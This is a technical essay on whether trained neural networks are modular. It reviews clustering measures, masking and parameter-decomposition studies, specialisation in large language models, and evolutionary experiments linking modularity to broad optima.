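The usual score for such a division is Q. Its originator, Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argued that counting the links between groups is not enough, since that count is lowest when every node is in the same group. A good division has fewer links between groups than chance would produce. For a graph with m links,

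Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links at node i, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of links one would expect between i and j if all the links were rewired at random and each node kept its number of links.

If a single link joins two triangles and each triangle is treated as a group, six of the seven links are inside the groups. Each triangle has half of the 14 link ends, so random wiring would put about half the links inside the groups, and Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the two nodes that the joining link connects into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group gives 0. Newman also tried the method on friendships in a karate club that later split after a dispute, and the division it produced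 matched the real one exactly.

This method searches for the division with the highest Q, and it nearly always finds modules. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) showed that random graphs have modularity in this sense by chance alone. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* (Peixoto, 2021) describes a random graph of 1,000 nodes with five links each. The division with the highest Q has 15 groups that look quite distinct, though the graph was built without any groups.

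Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the search can also miss real modules. Suppose the two triangles are part of a graph of 100 links, and each has one link to the rest of it. Each triangle then has eight link ends, so chance would produce 8 × 8 / 200 = 0.32 links between them. They have one, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. In the original graph of seven links, chance would have produced 3.5, so keeping them apart gave a higher Q. Whether merging raises Q therefore depends on the size of the surrounding graph, even when the links within and between the triangles stay the same.

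According to *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015), maximising modularity (Q) can't resolve a group with fewer than √(m/2) internal links, where m is the number of links in the whole network. In a network with 20,000 links, the limit is 100. In one of Peixoto's examples, maximising Q found only 18 of 30 groups. Very different divisions can also have almost the same Q, so even the division with the highest Q may not mean much.

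### Are trained networks clustered?

Newman's random graph can link any two nodes, whereas neurons usually connect only to neurons in adjacent layers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) therefore compares each trained network with copies in which the weights are shuffled within each layer. The copies differ from the original only in how those weights are arranged.

Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut instead of Q. For each group, they divided the strength of the links that leave the group by the total strength of the links at its nodes, then added up the results. Lower scores mean more clustering. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. In most of their experiments, they split a network into 12 groups, which would score about 11 if every neuron connected equally to every other.

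Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Late in training, they pruned the networks, gradually removing 90% of the weights. The networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and nearly all scored lower afterwards. Networks trained with pruning, or with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), were often more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

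Other results were less favourable. In small convolutional networks, the standard type for images, pruning did not increase clustering relative to the shuffled copies. Mid-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were typically no more clustered than their copies unless training included both dropout and pruning. In an earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more clustered than all 320 of its copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. That version calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

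Filan and colleagues also tried tasks that should encourage modules. They squeezed two digits into one image and trained some networks to report the last digit of their sum, a task where it helps to process each half of the image separately and combine the results at the end. For comparison, they trained other networks to name the digit class in images where both digits belonged to the same class. The addition networks were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their absolute scores were no better. The arrangement of the weights seems to reflect the structure of the task, but only weakly.

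### Do the clusters do anything?

Clusters of connections don't necessarily have separate functions, as Béna and Goodman's two-digit network showed. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the clusters in image classifiers do. They split each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

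A group of neurons counts as important if silencing it reduces the network's accuracy. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but the average cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no different from a random group, the average importance was 1.21 for clusters based on the weights of VGG-16, a large classifier. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a few clusters were very important, but the typical cluster was less important than a random group, and the average was 0.68.

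Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster respond to the same thing. They generated an image to excite each group of neurons as strongly as possible, and found that they could usually excite a cluster this way more strongly than a random group. This is decent evidence for specialisation in the large classifiers, where the result held even for clusters based only on weights. The evidence is weaker for the CIFAR-10 network, where clusters based on how similarly neurons respond scored about 1.35, but those based on weights scored between 0.87 and 1.01. Neurons that respond to the same images are easy to excite with a single image, so the higher score may mostly reflect how the clusters were chosen.

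However, the clusters didn't specialise by class. Silencing a cluster that specialised in recognising cats should reduce accuracy on cats more than on other classes, but silencing a cluster tended to affect the classes more evenly than silencing a random group did.

### Isolating a function with a mask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for the individual weights that a given function needs. They chose weights over neurons because they thought the weights do the computing, while a neuron may be only a "wire" that carries signals for several functions.

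Researchers first train a network normally and freeze its weights. They then choose a function, such as addition, and give every weight a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. At each step they sample a set of weights to keep, measure the error on the chosen function and adjust the probabilities, while a penalty pushes all of them down. The result is a mask that keeps some weights and removes the rest. Because a mask can't rescale weights, it has limited ability to create a new function rather than isolate an existing one.

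One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation.

Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed to add the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the other pair stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the other. Both networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights, whereas an engineer would probably build one adder and use it twice.

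Wentworth's definition doesn't require modules to be reusable. Two adders that exchange nothing have the smallest possible interface, so this network is highly modular by that definition. But the two pairs also had separate inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether weights were shared depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. They suggested that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network uses the same kind of weights to transform data and to direct it to the right module.

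The lack of reuse also appeared in a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. The researchers trained a network on all the commands and then fitted a mask to a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the network did badly on combinations such as "jump twice". If the network had learned one general rule for "twice", the other commands in that set should have been enough to preserve it.

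In image classifiers, by contrast, they found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one CIFAR-10 class. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found no clusters for particular classes, but the two findings are compatible because the weights that serve one class can be spread over neurons that serve many.

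Masks can only find modules for functions that the researcher specifies in advance. They also don't measure how much information passes between a module and the rest of the network.

### Why neurons may be the wrong unit

A network's graph of neurons and weights can change while its behaviour stays the same. For example, a ReLU neuron might receive a signal from one group of neurons and pass it to another, with both weights equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight and any bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten leaves the output unchanged. A clustering algorithm would now put the neuron with the first group, although the opposite change would put it with the second.

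The size of a weight also doesn't determine the size of the signal it carries. A large weight from a neuron that never switches on carries no signal. A neuron's bias, the constant added to its input, can affect whether it switches on, but Filan and colleagues leave biases out of their graphs.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few of the concepts are present at once. If a neuron belongs to two modules, dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups can't fully capture both.

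### The search for a better definition

The modularity project encountered these problems early. Its *Introduction* adopts a version of Q that corrects for the score that randomly placed links would get, but only "for lack of a better one". By July 2022, the project's members wanted a measure based on the information flowing between parts, which would also allow for modules within modules.

Counting the numbers that pass between two parts measures this flow only roughly. If a neuron responds only to whether its input is positive, and the input is positive half the time, the neuron effectively receives one bit of information, however precise the input is. If the input is positive nine times out of ten, the neuron effectively receives only 0.47 bits. Wentworth's count would be one number in both cases.

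Mutual information, an obvious alternative, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so it can be high even between two parts that exchange no signals. In the project's example, a network separately counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture, and the counts are related because ducks cast shadows. Subtracting the information that both parts get from the picture doesn't solve this. The picture determines everything that happens in the network, so nothing would be left, even when one part does depend on the other.

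The project's answer was to intervene. One sets part B to values that it normally takes on other inputs and watches how part C responds. The information that B sends to C is then

Σ P(b) · P(c | do(b)) · log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P(c)]

where the sum is over the possible values b and c, and do(b) means that the experimenter has set B to b. Suppose B and C each copy the same coin toss. Their mutual information is one bit, but changing B has no effect on C, so the new measure gives zero. If C copied B instead, it would give one bit.

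The most natural division of a network would then be the one whose parts exchange the least information. Even a network of 20 neurons can be split in two in 524,287 ways, so the project also considered substitutes that were easier to compute. One was the number of dimensions in the interface, which the members hoped to calculate from the Hessian of the network's output. They had no proof that their measure was right and had tried it only in a thought experiment with coin tosses. They had also begun to doubt that modules should be built out of neurons.

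### Changing coordinates

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes each layer using combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. It first finds the directions in which the layer's activity varies independently over the data, discards those that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to vary equally. Then, working backwards from the output, it calculates how strongly each direction affects the next layer. It discards directions with no effect and rotates the others so that each should influence as few features in the next layer as possible.

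For example, suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons' activations. The difference between them may vary a lot, but it has no effect on later layers. The method keeps the sum as a feature and drops the difference, whereas a graph of neurons would keep both neurons and all their links.

The new features are the nodes of a graph, and the strength of each link is the estimated influence of one feature on another. The researchers then searched for the division of the graph with the highest Q, using the logarithms of the link strengths, following the argument from degeneracy. They would have preferred to count how many features must be removed to disconnect two modules, which is much closer to Wentworth's idea of an interface, but this required too much computation.

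They first tried the method on five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually turn the numbers into waves of several frequencies, and the calculations for different frequencies should hardly interact, so one would expect a module for each frequency. The researchers found roughly this in one network, but they had picked it as the clearest case and tuned a setting of the algorithm for it. The modules in the other networks were less distinct, and the researchers concluded that the search was not reliable.

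They also tested networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. Two layers of this size have 3,600 possible links between them, but keeping only 25 links between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One path through the graph distinguished animals from vehicles. When the researchers corrected this feature by hand to match the true answer, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Still, these networks were poor classifiers, only somewhat better than a method with no hidden layers. Having few links also doesn't mean that the links fall into groups.

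The method failed in the two language models the researchers tested, the larger of which was GPT2-small, with 85 million parameters. Removing 80–95% of the links between GPT2-small's features increased the loss by less than 0.1, but the older method of principal components, which ignores effects on later layers, did almost as well. A few features recorded a word's position in the text, and most of the others were hard to interpret. The graphs showed no evidence of modules. The researchers suspected that superposition was the cause, since their method can't find more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

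### Splitting the parameters

Several of the same researchers then turned from activity to parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats the network's parameters as one long vector and splits it into a sum of pieces. The pieces must add up to the original parameters, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and each piece should be simple. The method assumes that the network's mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space.

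The linear network that copies two inputs shows how these requirements select a division. Take a single layer that does the copying, and suppose that only one input is active at a time. The layer's matrix can be written as a sum in either of these ways:

| Pieces | Needed when only the first input is active |
|---|---|
| Copy the first input; copy the second input | One |
| Copy the sum of the inputs; copy their difference | Both |

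Requiring few pieces selects the division into separate copiers. As described in the case against modularity, the modular and mixed versions of this network had equally broad optima, so this method can distinguish between descriptions that breadth alone cannot separate. The result depends on the data, though. If both inputs were always active, each division would need both of its pieces, and the requirement would not favor either division.

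The original method required a lot of computation, because every piece was as large as the whole network, and it was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation and made the method more robust, although the models it decomposed were only slightly larger and more complex than before. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the new method divides each weight matrix into pieces of rank one and learns to predict which pieces an input needs, instead of always choosing a fixed number. The same paper describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in parameter space from which one can reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs. Those gradients are closely related to the behavioural gradients in Hebbar's argument.

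*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the largest model so far, a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the parameters that convert words to numbers and back.

Each rank-one piece reads a single number from the incoming activity and writes it along a single direction. A separate network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every position in the text. The method then multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1 and checks that the model's output stays roughly the same. A piece with an importance of 0 should therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. Testing different combinations matters because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both would then change nothing, but removing only one would change the output, so the method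 has to count both as in use.

The 2025 version tests random combinations. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that do the most damage, and it penalizes any single piece that performs several unrelated functions.

The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One pair, for instance, detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Some pieces span several attention heads, so a search for modules among whole heads would have missed them. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

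The reconstruction is far from exact, however. The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, but at least 2.94 with only those the method marks as important, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of pieces changed the output moderately, while a search eight times as long changed it about 30 times as much. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't desirable, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the pieces marked as unimportant are really unused.

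It is also unclear whether these pieces are modules. A rank-one piece has the smallest possible interface, since only one number passes through it, but it does almost nothing internally. A module in Wentworth's sense would be a large group of such pieces that exchanges little information with other groups. The researchers developed a way to group the pieces, but they rarely used it because single pieces were usually understandable. Their results are therefore closer to a list of parts than to a division into modules.

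### Specialisation in large language models

Other researchers have looked for broad specialisation in much larger models and had more success with ordinary neurons than the earlier work would suggest. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

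For each task, they compared pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron, and kept the top 0.1%. The sets of neurons kept for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same area and 3.0% when they were in different areas. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four areas without using the area labels.

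They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity from the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in different areas. The separation was sharpest for language and weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so differences in vocabulary alone are less likely to explain the result.

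This is strong evidence for specialisation, but the areas are less separate than they may appear from the figures. If each task's list contains 1,000 neurons out of a million, an overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks from different areas share about 60 neurons, compared with about one for two random lists. The method also can't detect a neuron that is essential for both versions of a question if its activity is the same in both. Neurons that all the areas use could easily be like this, so the true overlap may be higher.

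Han and colleagues did not measure what passes between the four sets of neurons. Language processing has to supply the reasoning areas with a description of the problem, and they leave how it does so to later work. A model whose four specialised sets of neurons exchange thousands of quantities would be modular in function but not in Wentworth's sense.

One can also build modules in from the start. *EMO* (2026) trains a mixture of experts, a language model that sends each word to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. All the words in a document must share the same pool of experts, which leads groups of experts to specialise in subjects. The full model performs as well as an ordinary mixture of experts, and a small share of the experts remains useful without the others. So predicting text has solutions that are both accurate and fairly modular, which the argument from free directions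 requires. But since the training procedure forced the experts to group together, this doesn't show that ordinary training would find a similar solution.

### Failed searches as evidence

How much a failed search should count against modules depends on how likely the search was to find them if they exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has modules. If a method finds modules in 90% of the networks that have them and never reports false ones, a failed search should lower that probability to about 9%. If the method finds them in only 20%, the probability should fall to about 44%.

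*The Local Interaction Basis* is probably nearer the second case. Even on modular addition, where there was good reason to expect modules, it produced a clear division in only one of five networks, so its failure on GPT2-small is weak evidence that GPT2-small has no modules. The double-addition result is more informative. The masks did detect shared weights when one network both added and multiplied, so finding almost none between the two additions is good evidence that the network had learned addition twice.

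Positive results need the same scrutiny, because maximising the modularity score Q finds groups even in random graphs. Parameter decomposition will likewise divide any network into pieces, because it assumes that different inputs use different parts. Its results are stronger evidence of modules the fewer pieces each input needs and the better those pieces reproduce the network's behaviour.

If every failure to find modules can be blamed on the wrong choice of neurons, features or pieces, the hypothesis that networks are modular cannot be tested. One solution is to calibrate each method on networks whose structure is known. Béna and Goodman's networks would suit this well, because their two groups range from almost separate to fully connected. If a method recovered the groups when they were almost separate and reported none when they were fully connected, its failure on a language model would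 be much harder to dismiss.

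## Whether modular systems are in fact the broad ones

Almost none of the evidence on this question comes from measuring modularity and breadth together. The one direct test comes from the modularity project that Wentworth mentored, whose members reported in 2022 that modular solutions seemed to be broader in small networks. They gave no figures and asked others to repeat the experiment. Most other studies look for conditions that make networks modular, so they don't show whether breadth is involved.

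### Goals that vary

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each half of the retina had its own set of patterns that counted as objects. With a fixed goal, such as detecting whether both halves contained an object, the networks did not become modular. When the goal kept switching between "both halves" and "either half", the networks evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two outputs, and only that final part had to change when the goal switched.

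The usual explanation is that modular networks recover sooner after each switch because evolution only has to search the parameters of the part that must change. If that part holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. This explanation doesn't depend on how much a random mutation harms a network that already performs well.

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq tried to reproduce the retina result in 2022 and failed. Their networks were not modular whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection strategy made no difference. They used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original experiment did, and had not yet tried Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on logic circuits. They suspected that switching between the same two goals favors networks tuned to that particular switch, which needn't be modular. They proposed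 drawing instead from a large set of goals that share the same subproblems, and never repeating one. They also acknowledged that their setup might be unable to find modular solutions at all.

A reader tried something similar with gradient descent, training networks for 100 epochs on images of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. Some networks had to predict x + y throughout. Others had to predict ax + by, with a and b changing for the first 90 epochs and both set to 1 for the last 10. The reader then changed one digit and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. In a network with a separate part for each digit, many activations should not change. The average relative change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over roughly four runs of each. The reader was not satisfied with the measure, and some of the runs with varying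 goals failed to learn anything.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) did reproduce the original effect in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. They evolved networks on the same retina task and found that varying goals made the networks modular, though less so when the goals changed slowly. The effect is therefore probably real but sensitive to the setup.

### A cost on connections

The main experiment by Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "both halves" and compared two kinds of selection. Some populations evolved under selection for performance alone. In others, selection also favoured networks with a smaller total squared connection length, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

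| Median or share of runs | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |

Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The penalty also raised modularity on a task that needs information from the whole retina at once, but by less. Making mutations remove connections more often than they added them did not have this effect, even when removals were ten times as likely as additions. With a fixed goal, the penalty produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and combining the penalty with varying goals produced more.

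This result has held up better than Kashtan and Alon's. Clune and colleagues mention another group that found the same effect when optimising the layout of computer chips. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) confirmed it in evolved networks in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, although their team shares members with Clune's. Bushnaq and colleagues, who argue that modularity is associated with breadth, cite connection costs as a proposed main driver of modularity in biology.

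The direct penalty on connections is enough to explain these results without breadth, since the networks that perform well with the lowest penalty happen to be modular. Clune and colleagues say that mutations have smaller effects in modular networks because the effects stay within one part, but they cite earlier work for this rather than testing it. They could easily have tested it by mutating each finished network many times and counting how often it still classified all 256 possible patterns correctly.

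The populations that evolved for performance alone are, if anything, mild evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis. They mutated for 25,000 generations, and Clune and colleagues found that perfect networks exist at every level of modularity. If the modular ones were on much broader peaks, one might expect the populations to drift towards them, because the offspring of modular networks would survive mutation more often. But Q stayed at 0.18. The evidence is only mild because the typical population never reached perfect performance, so it may not have been near any perfect network.

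### Large changes from small mutations

Clune and colleagues measured how quickly networks adapt by taking networks that performed perfectly on "both halves" and changing the goal to "either half". Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, while those that had evolved without one took 65. In the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

This is close to Charlie Steiner's objection that biological modules seem to let small mutations make large, useful changes. Steiner put the distinction in symbols, with F for fitness, G for the genome and E for the environment. A broad peak has a small d²F/dG², but body-plan genes seem to provide a small dG/dE, which means the genome has to change only a little to suit a new environment.

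These properties are not just different. They can pull against each other. For a peak with a single parameter, the best value of G shifts with the environment at the rate

dG/dE = −(∂²F/∂G∂E) / (∂²F/∂G²)

The denominator is the curvature of the peak, so for a given effect of the environment on the slope, a broader, flatter peak moves further. The organism then has further to travel to reach it. For example, the fitness function −½hG² + EG has its peak at G = E/h. When E rises from 0 to 0.1, the peak moves by 0.1 if the curvature h is 1, but by only 0.025 if h is 4.

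A module could also change the numerator by shielding most of the genome from the environmental change, so this doesn't show that modular organisms sit on narrow peaks. But it does mean that fast adaptation, which is mostly what the evolutionary experiments found, is not evidence of breadth.

### The proposed experiments

In 2022 the modularity project published a list of ten experiments for others to run. Only two concern breadth. One would directly test whether modular solutions are broader. Researchers would train a network to zero loss many times, score each solution for modularity, then vary the parameters slightly and measure how quickly the loss rises. The other is to build tools for visualising the flat directions around an optimum.

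The remaining eight are about what produces modules and how to measure them. They include varying goals in modern networks, repeating Kashtan and Alon's logic-circuit experiment, penalising long connections, adding noise to the inputs, and checking whether larger networks are more modular. The reader's digit experiment attempted the first of these.

The project tried the direct test itself, using simple networks and the retina task. None of the five posts in its *Selection Theorems* series is devoted to the result, and without details the result is hard to judge. The project also found that two modularity scores, one based on weights and one on derivatives, could give different answers about whether the same network was modular, so the test's outcome may depend on which score is used. If a penalty on connections produced the modular solutions, they probably also had fewer or smaller weights,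 which changes the curvature by itself.

### Noise as a stand-in for breadth

Another reader of the project's posts proposed that training a network with internal noise should favour modules, because if modular solutions are broader, they should also tolerate more noise.

The experiments by Qian and colleagues, in which only noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced modules, come close to testing this idea. They added noise to the activity rather than the parameters, but in one of their settings the two are equivalent. When the size of the noise is proportional to a neuron's activity h, the next layer receives h(1 + 0.1z) instead of h, where z is a random number. Multiplying all the neuron's outgoing weights by 1 + 0.1z would have the same effect. Training with this noise therefore favours networks that still work when their weights change by about 10%, with new changes drawn for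 every input.

Dropout is noise of the same type but much larger. If half the neurons are off and the rest double their output to compensate, a neuron whose output would be h sends either 0 or 2h. The mean is h and so is the standard deviation, which is ten times the noise in Qian and colleagues' experiment. This may be why *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports that networks trained with dropout are much more modular. But dropout alone was not enough for the mid-sized image networks in the later version of that study.

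For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues derived the extra error that noise of this type adds on average:

ΔL = σ² Σ wᵢⱼ² hⱼ²

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i, and σ is the strength of the noise. With fixed-size noise, the hⱼ² factor drops out, leaving the sum of squared weights, which mixing signals need not change. Weight decay penalises the same sum, so it does not favour separating signals either.

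Whether mixing increases the loss under proportional noise depends on the nonlinearity. In the network that copies two inputs, the mixed solution's hidden neurons carry the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by √2. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the neurons are linear, every neuron in both the modular and mixed solutions has a mean squared activity of 1, and its squared outgoing weights sum to 1. Noise therefore increases the loss equally in both solutions. This agrees with a control experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which a linear network learned to copy four inputs under proportional noise and stayed thoroughly mixed.

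ReLU neurons can't output negative numbers, so each needs a bias large enough to keep its signal from being cut off. A neuron that carries one input needs a bias of 1, so its activity is 0 or 2, with a mean square of 2. A neuron that carries the sum or the difference needs a bias of √2, because its signal ranges from −√2 to √2. Its activity is 0, √2 or 2√2, with a mean square of 3. The mixed solution is more exposed to noise because its neurons need higher activity.

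This concerns the network's average sensitivity, whereas breadth depends on volume, so it only resembles the link between modularity and breadth that Wentworth wanted. The table compares the output layers of the two solutions, with the first layer held fixed. Each output has two weights and a bias.

| | Modular | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error from 10% noise in activity | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Extra error from noise of 0.1 in every output-layer parameter | 0.10 | 0.14 |
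| Determinant of the Hessian, for each output | 8 | 8 |

The modular solution is less sensitive to both kinds of noise, but the determinants are equal, so the two low-loss regions have the same volume. The hidden signals are larger in the mixed solution, which makes the loss more sensitive to each weight on its own. They also overlap more, so a change in one weight can better compensate for a change in another, and this exactly cancels the effect of the larger signals on the volume.

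A network that tolerates noise well needn't have a broader optimum. The rise in loss under random noise depends on the sum of the curvatures, and Hebbar objected to most flatness measures for the same reason. Noise scaled to each weight's size has a further bias because it leaves zero weights at zero. It therefore never disturbs the severed connections between modules, which are the parameters most likely to make a modular optimum narrow.

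Qian and colleagues also found that stronger noise made their networks more modular but increased their error on the task when the noise was off. Comparing their most and least modular networks would therefore mean comparing networks with different task performance.

### Disturbing the weights

*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) seems to report the closest published test, which perturbed the parameters of networks with and without modules. The networks read a string of bits one at a time and reported whether the last N contained an odd number of ones. Training began with N = 2 and raised N by one whenever the network succeeded.

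The undivided networks had a single pool of neurons and gained only a new output for each N. The modular networks gained a whole new module for each N, connected to the module before it. The researchers chose the sizes so that both types would have about the same number of trainable parameters at N = 30. They then added noise to the weights:

W̃ = W + ε · ‖W‖ · ξ/‖ξ‖

where ξ is a random vector and ε is the length of the disturbance relative to the length of the weight vector. They counted how many of the tasks each network could still perform with more than 90% accuracy.

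The modular networks withstood larger disturbances to their connections but were more fragile to noise in the neurons' time constants, which set how quickly each neuron responds to its input. So which type of network looks broader can depend on which parameters a researcher disturbs.

The results within the modular networks are perhaps more informative. Disturbing the connections between modules did more damage than disturbing those inside them, which fits Wentworth's picture of modules that tolerate change inside but have strict requirements at their interfaces. But the modules for the hardest tasks were affected most, because errors built up along the chain, and Wentworth's argument about containing damage fails in that situation. The networks also performed well when the researchers fixed the weights inside the modules and trained only the connections between them. Evidently, many different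 interiors work as long as the interfaces can adjust, a kind of freedom that Wentworth's original count left out.

As a test of breadth, the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The modular networks performed better before any noise was added, so they had further to fall.
- The two types trained differently. Each new module began as a copy of the previous one, and the earlier modules were frozen.
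- Most of the possible connections between modules didn't exist, so the noise could not disturb them.
- The networks matched in their total number of parameters but not in the kinds. At N = 30, a modular network with 15 neurons per module has 435 neurons, while its undivided counterpart has 91. It therefore has almost five times as many time constants.

The noise was also in random directions, so, like the noise in neurons, it mainly tests average curvature. Hamidi and colleagues give good evidence that their modular design is robust to errors in its connections, but they do not show that it occupies more of a shared parameter space.

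### Measuring one component at a time

A different approach is to measure breadth separately for each part of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* does this for a small attention-only language model. The researchers computed a local learning coefficient for each head by varying only that head's parameters and holding the rest fixed. They found that heads with similar roles had similar coefficient curves over training.

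This is evidence that the shape of the loss around a component reflects what the component does. It doesn't compare modular networks with undivided ones, because all the heads belong to one network whose architecture already divides it into heads.

If parts of a network don't interact, their coefficients add up to the coefficient of the whole, so the method could also test whether parts interact, and in which way, by comparing that sum with the whole network's coefficient. The toy network that outputs abx, with a and b as its two parts, shows both possibilities.

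| Loss | LLC of a alone | LLC of b alone | Sum | LLC of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b², at a = b = 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| (ab − 1)², at a = b = 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| a²b², at a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The whole has a lower coefficient than the sum of its parts' coefficients when the parts can compensate for each other, as at a = b = 1, and a higher one when their free directions interfere, as at a = b = 0. Large networks will contain both effects, which may partly cancel, but the difference would still show which is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument and the case against modularity differ on this point.

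### Curvature, memorisation and generality

Bushnaq's informal argument links modularity to abstraction, then to generality, and then to breadth. There is some evidence about the ends of this chain. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports that networks become somewhat modular as their accuracy improves, but much less so when they train on random data, which they can't learn by finding a general rule. So modularity seems to develop more when there is a real pattern to learn.

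Merullo and colleagues (2025) used curvature to separate memorised from general computation. They split the weights of trained models into components according to how sharply the loss curves along each, averaged over many inputs. After the low-curvature components were removed, the models recited much less memorised text and kept much of their general reasoning, but got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts.

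The general mechanisms turn out to lie along the steep directions, which seems to contradict the idea that general solutions are broad. This happens because curvature is averaged over inputs. A direction that matters for only one input in 1,000 contributes a thousandth as much to the average curvature as an equally steep direction that matters for every input.

The general solution can still have the larger low-loss volume. Suppose one network memorises 1,000 items along 1,000 separate directions, each with an average curvature of 0.001. Another uses a single rule with a curvature of 1 and leaves the other 999 directions flat. The curvatures add up to 1 in both networks. But with a constant of 0.0001 added to each curvature, as in Hebbar's fix, the general network's low-loss region is more than 10^500 times larger, because it has so many flat directions, even though its one curved direction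 is much steeper than any of the memorising network's.

This supports the step from generality to breadth, at least for networks that free the directions they no longer need. It isn't evidence about modules, because the single rule could be spread across the entire network while the 1,000 memorised items sit in 1,000 compartments that don't interact. Merullo and colleagues also studied individual trained models, so they did not compare modular networks with undivided ones.

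### A comparison that could be run

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of low-loss volume, or of the LLC, between modular and non-modular networks that perform equally well in the same parameter space. The tools to do this exist, and the four-function task of Qian and colleagues would be a good place to start, because ordinary training on it produces non-modular networks and training with a known penalty produces modular ones.

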